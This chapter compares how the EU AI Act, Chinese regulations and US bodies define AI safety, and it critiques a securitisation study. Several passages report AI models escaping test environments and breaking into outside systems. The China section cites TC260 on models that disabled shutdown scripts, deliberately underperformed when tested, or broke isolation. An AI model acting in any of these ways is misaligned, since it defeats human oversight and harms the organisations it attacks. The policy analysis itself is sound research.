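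The claim that no conversion rule exists is too strong when applied to terminology. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft table, matches the agency's terms for trustworthy AI with those in the proposed EU AI Act, the Blueprint and other documents. It pairs "valid and reliable" in the American framework with "robustness" and "accuracy" in the European proposal, and "safe" with "safety". Guo and Zhang could fairly reply that a table of equivalent terms does not oblige an EU inspector to accept an American test report. They use "conversion" to mean that kind of recognition. Whether it can happen depends on institutions, so it cannot be determined by counting words.

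The study's wording leaves the strength of its claim unclear. It calls alignment through technical adjustment "operationally impossible" in one passage, describes the cost of alignment as "structurally prohibitive" in another, and ends by recommending "mechanisms of translation" between the regimes. If translation is possible at some cost, the objects are not strictly incommensurable, and the useful question is how high that cost is, which the study does not measure. The argument against explanations based on rivalry also has a gap, since two states can compete for the same chips, engineers and models however differently their regulations define them.

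Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record how a government means to regulate, and that practice may differ. They suggest case studies and fieldwork in agencies to find out whether the differences they found persist in daily work. They also note that the study covers only the three largest AI powers, leaving out middle powers and the Global South, and only two years in a field whose vocabulary may soon change.

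The study barely examines securitisation, although the term is in its title. Securitisation succeeds only if an audience accepts a claim about survival, and the study identifies no audience in any of the three jurisdictions. It does not look for exceptional measures either, and most of its documents are of a kind that governments publish through ordinary channels. "Threat" occurs near *anquan* in the Chinese texts and near "safety" in the European ones, but the word's presence does not show who claimed that something was in danger, who agreed, or what officials could then do that they could not do before.

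## The EU AI Act: safety as a condition for selling a product

Guo and Zhang concluded from word counts that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a chain of certificates before it can go on sale. The legal provisions are a better test of that claim. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) follows a method the EU has used since the 1980s for goods such as toys and lifts. Legislators set broad requirements, and standards bodies write the technical details. A manufacturer that meets the requirements puts a CE mark on the product and may sell it in every member state. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

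### How the Act gives officials something to check

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because the system must infer, the definition excludes a payroll program that only applies rules written by its programmers but includes a program that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer.

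The Act's definition of an AI system does not mention danger. A system's risk classification depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same software can therefore be free of most of the Act's requirements in one use and count as "high-risk" in another.

Article 6 uses two lists to identify high-risk AI systems. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under this list if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

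Annex I mostly concerns physical harm, which fits how closely EU texts link "safety" to "health". Annex III mostly concerns people's rights and opportunities. An unfairly rejected job applicant has suffered no physical injury, but the Act deals with the rejection using tools the EU developed for faulty goods.

### A CV-screening tool on its way to the market

Suppose a small company in Lyon builds a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The program is high-risk by default because Annex III covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a common format. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as this program does when it scores applicants from their personal data.

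The company must then meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable. It must examine its training data for bias, keep automatic logs, write instructions for employers, and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. It must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figure for this. The company must document all this in a technical file.

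For this tool, the company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, its technical file, and whether its development process matches the file. Nobody outside the company has to read any of this before the sale. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, enters the tool in an EU database and starts selling. Employers who buy the tool must tell applicants that they are using it and assign a competent person to oversee it.

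Officials mostly become involved after the sale, through what the EU calls market surveillance. The national authority can demand the technical file, the training data and, if it needs more, the source code. It can order the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The company must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days.

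The tool's supervisor now depends on who developed the underlying model. Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, give the European Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. A French authority therefore supervises the Lyon company's tool if it uses another firm's model, while the AI Office supervises an identical tool that a large AI developer builds on its own model.

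### When an outside body has to look

Guo and Zhang's picture gives notified bodies a central role. Article 43, as amended by the Omnibus, gives them a smaller one.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, exams or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
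| Biometric systems without complete standards | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, migration or asylum authorities, where the outside procedure applies | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU has recognised as a way of meeting its legal requirements. They are late. Without them, the provider of a biometric system must have it assessed by a notified body, while the provider of a CV-screening tool still assesses its own compliance, but with no official standard to use.

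The rules for Annex I products also let some manufacturers avoid outside assessment. A product normally enters the high-risk class because its own law requires such an assessment, but some of those laws let the manufacturer apply harmonised standards instead. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when they add AI to a product, provided the standards also cover the AI Act's requirements.

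The certification chain therefore exists for many medical devices but not for most of the uses in Annex III. Guo and Zhang are right that a sale depends on a legal procedure, but in most Annex III cases the seller decides whether it has complied, and officials can dispute that decision only later. This gives the committees that write the standards a good deal of influence, since they will largely determine what a careful self-assessment contains.

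### A second object: the model with systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal based its duties on an AI system's intended purpose, which suited a CV-screening tool but not a model that can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. In negotiations that ended in December 2023, legislators therefore agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

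A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of 100 billion parameters stays just under the threshold and one of 120 billion exceeds it:

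- 6 × (1.0 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.0 × 10²⁴
- 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁵

Two models on either side of the threshold might be almost equally capable, so the threshold is only a starting point. A provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission adds, in guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The advantage of counting operations is that a company can do it before anyone knows the model's capabilities.

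Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. A company that signs it writes a framework defining levels of risk in advance and stating what it will do at each level. Before placing a model on the market, the company prepares a report for the AI Office, normally with evidence from independent evaluators. It must also guard against theft of the model's parameters, including by its own staff. The chapter singles out four dangers: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

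Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, using technical access that the provider must grant. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how it may obtain that access and appoint independent experts. A panel of scientists can also prompt action by issuing an alert about a model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent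 Experts* explains that this requires a simple majority of the panel's members.

### Is a general-purpose model a product?

Much of the EU AI Act's legal vocabulary suggests that it treats safety as a condition for selling a product. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Commission's penalties come partly from product law. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who warned in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

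The procedure for general-purpose models is quite different, though. They need no conformity assessment, CE mark or notified body, and they have no single intended purpose to be assessed against. The compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model, regardless of how the buyer uses it. The Act defines systemic risk by effects on public health, public security or society as a whole, which no assessment of an individual sale would reveal. A recall would achieve little if the developer had published the model's parameters and thousands of people had copied them.

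The duties look more like those of a bank, which must maintain its risk controls and report to its supervisor for as long as it operates. The model is a product in that selling it brings the company under the Act, but much of what the AI Office then examines is the company's conduct.

### What the Act leaves to national security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if companies or governments supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Act could hardly have covered it. Because the exemption requires an exclusive purpose, a system that a company sells to both an army and a police force remains under the Act.

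The Act is hard to reconcile with Guo and Zhang's assumption that the EU has securitised AI. It protects health, safety, fundamental rights and the internal market. It mostly addresses conditions such as biased data and poor testing, and names no adversary. The Commission made its case to the European Parliament and the member states' governments through the ordinary legislative procedure, and the resulting law consists largely of duties to test, document and report. This risk-based framing counts as securitisation only on the wider definition. The rules for models come closer to traditional security policy because they deal with weapons and cyberattacks, but they too rely on assessments and reports.

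Exceptional measures elsewhere in the Act loosen its requirements. Article 46 lets an authority allow the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons of public security. In urgent cases, the police can start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after use. High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are also registered in a non-public section of the EU database.

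The threats that justify these provisions are crime, irregular migration or an immediate danger to life, and AI is a means of defence against them. In *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, Chander and Gürses (2024) argue that the EU's digital agenda strengthens securitisation through military, police and migration projects. They discuss what European governments use the technology for, which does not show that those governments regard AI itself as a threat to survival.

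### More security in regulation

Security concerns may also change a commercial law without producing an emergency. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, drew on research on the "regulatory security state", Andreas Kruck and Moritz Weiss's term for a state that provides security by making rules for companies, which leaves it less direct control. Mügge argued that security concerns also shape regulation. When officials come to see digital technology as a security matter, security aims enter areas of regulation that commercial motives used to dominate.

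Mügge used the EU's emerging AI policy as an example and considered two questions about it undecided: whether the EU should regulate AI mainly in view of its military implications, and whether a security alliance with the United States should take priority over the EU's wish to govern AI in its own way. The journal accepted the article in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before legislators agreed on the Act, so it is an early diagnosis based on one example.

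The final law went against the military view by excluding purely military systems in Article 2(3). The alliance did not stop the EU from adopting its own rules either. By July 2026 President Trump was accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reported after the EU fined Google. However, the rules for general-purpose models support Mügge's broader argument. The 2021 proposal had no separate regime for such models, but providers must now consider biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of their models under a law meant to keep the internal market working.

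Industrial policy may have changed more. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) examines four EU measures, on semiconductors, foreign subsidies, joint industrial projects and critical raw materials. It finds that the Commission overcame business opposition by presenting intervention as a way to protect the single market. But tight budgets and disagreements between member states limited what the Commission could do, and securitisation went further than formal legal change.

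The EU's 2026 push for technological sovereignty applies similar reasoning to AI. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the AI Office's new enforcement team as part of this strategy, which combines digital regulation with investment in AI infrastructure. The danger is dependence on American software companies and Chinese goods, and the aim is to protect Europe's ability to act independently. Whether a developer has tested its model properly is a separate concern, but dependence can also affect testing. US export controls, for example, delayed the EU's own testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months.

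### The Digital Omnibus and the first enforcement

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties; most transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
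| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

The company in Lyon can therefore sell its tool for another year without a conformity assessment. If it puts the tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version after that date until it significantly changes the design.

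The Omnibus also narrows the high-risk class. Software that only shortens waiting times for a lift no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moves out of the Act's main requirements but remains under product law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.

Enforcement against model providers began comparatively quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, across the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the requests concerned ordinary paperwork. Mondaq's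 *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of requests to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and another about security, external evaluations and monitoring.

Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July posed a harder case. During tests, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

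Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the internal market. An official gave a narrower reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

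The wording only partly supports the Commission. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape well. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale, or if it could show that the company's risk assessment for models on the market was inadequate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

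Staffing also limits the AI Office. It reportedly has between 125 and 140 staff, and Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety. The office has not yet fined a provider or recalled a model under these powers, so its influence over the largest developers is largely untested.

### Whether the object of regulation moved

The Act still regulates products, but legislators added models as a second object of regulation in 2023, so the 2026 incidents cannot explain the addition. In practice, the emphasis has shifted much further towards models. The high-risk rules for products still lack their standards, while the Commission's first investigative steps under the Act concern the companies that develop models. If the Commission's reading of the testing exemption survives a challenge, its authority will extend into a developer's laboratory before any sale.

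Institutional logics partly explain this, since the EU responded to a new kind of danger with the powers it already had and described it in familiar terms. Even when an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers, the Commission bases its authority to intervene on the effect on the internal market. The theory does less to explain the compute threshold and the continuing supervision of developers, which have no close parallel in the law on toys or lifts.

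## China: one word for safety and security, and rules for public-facing services

Chinese writers can narrow the word *anquan* (安全) by adding a second word, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). "AI *anquan*" is still broad, so a policy on it can concern a chatbot's factual errors, a stolen model or the survival of the government. Guo and Zhang concluded from the word's closeness to "stability" that Chinese policy merges technical faults with political danger.

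Using one word for safety and security is weak evidence that a country's policy doesn't distinguish between them. German also has a single word, *Sicherheit*. The German text of the EU AI Act, which has the same legal force as the English one, uses it both for the safety the Act protects and for the national security it leaves to member states. Translators from Chinese must choose between the two English words. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a set of recommendations from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *anquan* appears as "safety" in the English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

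Official doctrine is better evidence of how Chinese leaders connect the two meanings. In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic national security concept", which at first listed 11 fields, from political and military security to culture, ecology and technology. Its stated purpose is the security of the people, and its foundation is political security, above all the rule of the Communist Party. China wrote the concept into its National Security Law in 2015. In May 2023 the party's National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called for better security governance of AI.

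This doctrine makes securitisation harder to detect in China. If ecology, culture and technology belong to national security in ordinary times, an official who calls AI a security matter may only be adding it to a long list. The official's subsequent actions matter more than the label.

### Falling behind, and losing control of information

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argued that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The appeal drew on the regime's concern for its own security, rivalry with other great powers, and old anxieties about Chinese technology, including memories of the "century of humiliation" by foreign powers. In this account, the danger is that China will lack advanced AI, so the remedy is to build more of it, which does not require inspecting models.

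In Zeng's view, security language may persuade a provincial government to fund AI, but it also alarms foreign governments, which respond with security policies of their own, and it discourages investors and entrepreneurs. The industry could become inward-looking and techno-nationalist, which would make it harder for China to lead the world in AI.

In Zeng's account, the audience is the local governments and companies that Beijing relies on to carry out its plans. It is hard to tell whether the appeal to security persuaded them, because local officials also stood to gain investment, tax revenue and promotion from AI projects. They might have built the same industrial parks if Beijing had spoken only of growth. Zeng's later book gives economic priorities more weight than security in explaining Chinese AI policy.

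Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 raised concerns in China about ideological and regime security, as well as about losing ground to the United States. Deleting posts does little to control a chatbot's answers about Taiwan or the Communist Party in millions of private conversations. China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability while promoting its own developers. Zeng describes the result as a security dilemma, in which each country's progress looks like a threat to the other. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek later caused similar anxiety in the United States. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, treats leadership in AI as a source of influence over technical standards, productivity and the control of information.

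Alarm over ChatGPT probably sped up China's next set of rules, but it does not explain their form. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, already had most of the tools, and its earlier work had settled what officials would check. Since 2018 it had required security assessments for blogs, chat groups and similar services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Companies began filing their recommendation algorithms with it in 2022. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and machine-written text, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared.

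### A chatbot on its way to the public

The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. For example, the Measures do not apply to a company's language model while only its staff use it.

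Once the company prepares a public launch, Article 9 makes it responsible for whatever the chatbot produces, with the legal duties of a producer of online content. Article 4 forbids output that incites subversion, endangers national security, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. It also requires measures against discrimination and respect for intellectual property, privacy and health. Article 17 requires a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, this includes a general chatbot open to the public.

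TC260 specified how to do the assessment in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services of February 2024, and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are infringements of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. The company must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then tests the remaining data and the model's answers.

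| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
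| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

One refusal test limits improper answers and the other limits improper refusals, so a chatbot that declined to discuss politics at all would do well on the first but fail the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes. With samples of 300, the company can pass with up to 15 errors on each test.

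A 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000. That is tolerable for most objectionable content, since a single bad answer rarely does much damage and the company can add filters. It would be a poor standard for instructions on making a nerve agent, where one accurate answer might be enough to cause serious harm. The same document warns providers about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about AI that can help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank or pass rate for those dangers.

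The company submits its assessment, test questions and blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the CAC, whose officials can question the chatbot themselves before the central office decides. For a public chatbot, this procedure works more like a licence than a notification, because the company waits for a filing number before it launches. The Chinese term is *bei'an* (备案), "filing". The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model go through a simpler local registration.

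According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products after August.

After the launch, if the company finds illegal output, it must stop it, retrain or adjust the model to prevent a repetition, and report the matter. Since 1 September 2025, labelling measures have also required it to put a visible or audible notice on many kinds of chatbot output, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that distribute the file must check for the hidden label and warn their users. Users can request a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. *China's CAC Moves to Active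 AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

Labels help viewers recognise fakes and let officials trace content to the company that generated it. The obligation therefore still applies to the output after it leaves the chatbot. Officials examine the model during the filing, mainly by checking its answers, but they do so only because the public is about to use it.

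### What stays outside the service rules

The CV-screening tool from Lyon must eventually pass a conformity assessment before its developer can sell it in the EU. A Chinese employer that ranks applicants with an internal program does not have to file anything under the generative-AI measures, although China's personal information law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. A chatbot that discusses history with the public needs a filing number in China. In the EU, its provider mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, though whoever developed the underlying model also has duties. This contrast supports Guo and Zhang's claim about different objects better than their word counts do.

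Because the rules exempt internal use, they also miss a danger that has little to do with public opinion. A model can find security flaws in other companies' software, or break out of a test environment, before the public has used it. The Hangzhou company could run such a model for years without making a filing. The EU's exemption for research and testing before a sale creates a similar problem.

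### Loss of control in Chinese policy

TC260's safety frameworks are strong evidence that Chinese officials mean more than social stability when they speak of AI safety, although the filing rules could suggest otherwise. According to The Standard, the first version, in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

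By September 2026, TC260 was describing such behaviour as having already happened. Version 3.0 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and attacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also considers whether self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control. These dangers do not depend on what a model tells users about the Communist Party.

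The same framework also covers political dangers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean analysis, points to entries on illegal information that threatens ideological security and on "cognitive warfare", the manipulation of what a population believes. TC260 also counts it as a safety risk when "individual countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. Under this classification, an American official who restricts chip sales to China to protect national security creates an AI safety risk. The framework nonetheless calls promoting innovation the "first priority", so it is an unlikely basis for slowing development.

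The framework is also not binding, but regulators can use it as a yardstick, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Too many improper answers about politics can keep the Hangzhou company's chatbot off the market, but the generative-AI measures set no test for whether the model hides its abilities from evaluators. Chinese officials worry about both problems, though until 2026 their compulsory checks were mostly for improper political answers.

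That has started to change. A May 2026 policy from the CAC, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that a mandatory national standard for agents is being prepared. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported a state-led benchmark for testing large models, though the concerns behind it include data leaks and invented facts. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that in November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster legislation covering a model's whole life cycle, from development to use, and said that developers should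 disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

Chinese experts had pressed for more attention to catastrophic risks well before this. Their most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" before "safety".

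Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It did not test models itself, but several members did, in tests ranging from whether a model's output might harm the national image to whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues consider the experts' concern genuine but suspect that the government supported them largely to gain a voice in international discussions. The association's official status is unclear and it has no power to demand access to a model, so its existence is modest evidence of what the state will enforce.

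Officials also frame the danger differently for different audiences. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, used a threat-based framing when he wrote in a government outlet that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Within days a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), urged all countries to cooperate so that AI would not get "out of control".

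### From public services to exports

Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main security statutes. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It requires no tests or filings from companies, so its main effect is to give later rules a firmer legal basis. The amendments also write the holistic national security concept into the law.

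Export policy has gone further towards regulating models. In July 2026, weeks after the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models, a Business Standard column described reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss banning exports of top models. Officials also reportedly wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI startups. They had already told Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital, and had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the agent developer Manus.

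On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the list. The proposed bans cover certain AI tools for generating malicious code, models trained on the state's most sensitive "core data", and high-performance agents for defence, core government systems and critical infrastructure. Exporters would need a licence for a model's core technology, including its weights (its trained parameters), source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

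- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the European figure but falls well short of the Chinese one. The parameter count matters more because many Chinese models activate only a small part of their network for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the usual estimate would be:

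6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.7 × 10²⁵

The model already exceeds the parameter threshold, but a developer would have to train this design on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters and notes that a developer could design a new one to stay just below that size.

Offering a model above a threshold to foreign users does not always require a licence. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the requirement depends on whether restricted technology is transferred out of China.

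| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
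| By new open release of the weights | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Training data can also bring a model under the controls. The law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a company may need a licence to send weights abroad if it trained the model on "important data", even if the data stay in China. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the CAC's definition of such data includes information whose leak could endanger social stability. Models are exempt if important data make up no more than 0.1% of their training material and they meet further conditions.

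Licensing will begin only when the ministries adopt a final catalogue, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. Registration also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology. ChinaTalk links this rule to the Manus case, in which the company had moved to Singapore before being sold and officials had to use an investment review to undo the sale. A week later, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

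### Security or industrial advantage?

The commerce ministry justifies the controls in strong security language. It warns that "non-state actors" or malicious entities could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and says the rules will keep AI under human control. It also describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, much as Dutch officials presented flood protection as business as usual.

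The rest of the list makes the security explanation less convincing. The same proposal covers 12 solar technologies, for which the ministry also cites national security, and it comes from a catalogue that China has recently used to protect its lead in rare earths and batteries. The treatment of open models also weakens the explanation. Developers cannot recall published weights, so open release is the riskiest route if misuse is the main concern, yet the ministry offers it an automatic licence. Colville asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether such licences will amount to more than paperwork. The proposed ban on tools for malicious code fits the security explanation much better, because automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, not banned ones.

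Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The proposed ban may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole cause. Z.AI carried out security reviews before releasing a model in August, two months before the ban was proposed, and American developers had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months.

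China is therefore beginning to regulate models themselves, at least when they cross the border. The 2023 measures apply only when a service reaches the public, so they cover a chatbot offered to people in China but not the same model used inside a laboratory. The export draft would make a model's size, computation and ranking legally significant, but it covers only the transfer of weights abroad, not a chatbot offered to foreigners. A very capable model that a company keeps in China for its own use falls under neither set of rules. The planned life-cycle legislation could close that gap. The export rules do not, because they depend on where a model is sent, not on whether its developer has tested it.

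The division of work between agencies explains these rules better than Guo and Zhang's single holistic state logic. The CAC regulates AI as a source of online content, using assessments and filings it had developed for the internet. The commerce ministry regulates AI as a technology for export, using a catalogue that dates from 2001.

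## Two security vocabularies within the US government, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024, US government bodies differed on what danger AI posed. A commission set up by Congress described AI mainly as a contest with China, while the White House described it mainly as a source of risks for government departments to manage.

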